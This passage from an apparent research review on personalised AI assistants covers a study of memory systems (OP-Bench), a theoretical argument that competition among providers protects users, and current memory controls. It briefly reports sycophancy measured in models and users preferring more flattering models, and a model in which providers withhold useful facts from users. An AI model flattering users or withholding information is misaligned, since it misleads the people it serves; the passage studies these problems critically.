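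A shared model can also narrow people's views. Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Wu and Bodhwani argue that accurately predicting each person's preferences does not show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. Gârbacea proposes a constraint to protect the diversity of views, similar to a safety constraint. Developers would need a way to measure diversity, and the share of useful options in PRISK could be a starting point.

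In the other study, *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users taken from a collection of long conversations. They tested six models, without memory and with four memory systems, for irrelevant personal details, repetition of the same details across different questions, and sycophancy. Every memory system lowered the overall score, by 26.2% to 61.1% relative to the score without memory. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini's score for avoiding irrelevant details fell from 99.9 to between 38.0 and 77.6.

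The memory systems often retrieved personal information that had nothing to do with the question. In PRISK, memory alone caused little of this problem, probably because the system first checked whether the question needed memory. Leaving the information out may work better than filtering it afterwards. Hu and colleagues found that filtering gave limited improvement and often weakened useful personalisation.

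Both studies put personal information in the prompt, so they do not show what a personalised reward model would do. Neither study surveyed the users concerned about whether the answers felt intrusive.

### Whether competition could protect users

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, argue from a theoretical model that personalisation can protect users even when no provider shares their goals. In the model, each provider first commits to how its AI will converse. Each user then picks the provider that serves them best, talks to its AI and takes an action.

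The argument depends on a condition called Weak Market Alignment. Let Fⱼᵢ be how much provider j likes what user i does. The condition requires, approximately and up to a constant, that:

- provider j's benefit = Σᵢ λⱼᵢ Fⱼᵢ, a weighted sum over users
- user i's benefit = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ Fⱼᵢ, a weighted sum over providers

A user's interests must match some weighted combination of the providers' interests, with no negative weights, but they need not match those of any single provider.

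If providers can treat each user differently, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information the providers share. If a user were doing much worse, at least one provider could gain by offering that user something better, without changing what anyone else receives.

Providers may withhold useful information when every user gets the same model. Suppose two providers know a fact that two users need. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if User 1 acts on the fact and 2/3 if User 2 gives up for lack of it. Provider 2 has the same gains with the users swapped. With one public model each, a provider that reveals the fact informs both users and gains 1/3 instead of 2/3, so both stay silent. With personalised models, Provider 1 informs User 1 and Provider 2 informs User 2. Each provider gains only 1/3, but neither can do better by withholding the fact.

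Collina and colleagues checked the condition using survey data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The condition held fairly well, and better as they added models, although some groups were harder to match. The result supports the assumption about interests but does not test how people choose.

The theory assumes that users learn which provider benefits them and then choose it, which is doubtful. Participants in the PRISM follow-up rated more sycophantic models higher. If people choose a provider for its flattery, competition will reward flattery. Users may also find it harder to switch once one company's model has stored years of useful information about them.

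### What users can adjust today

The controls on leading assistants mostly concern stored information. Kirk and colleagues describe how OpenAI introduced custom fine-tuning, then specialised assistants and, in early 2024, a memory for ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues list ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as commercial systems with persistent memory, and cite Google's April 2026 documentation for Gemini Enterprise, which covers user profiles, saved memories, connected data sources and administrator controls. These controls give an employer's administrator something like Tier Two authority over employees.

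These features change the model's input and do not require a separate reward model for each user, so their existence is not evidence that developers train such models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more conventional arrangement built on Llama 3, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

Gârbacea argues that users should be able to view, correct and delete the preferences a system has learned about them. This is straightforward for a saved memory such as "prefers short answers", but a personalised reward model would need its own controls. It might store a preference as a weight of 1.4 on a learned base function, which would mean nothing to most users unless the developer could explain what the function measures.
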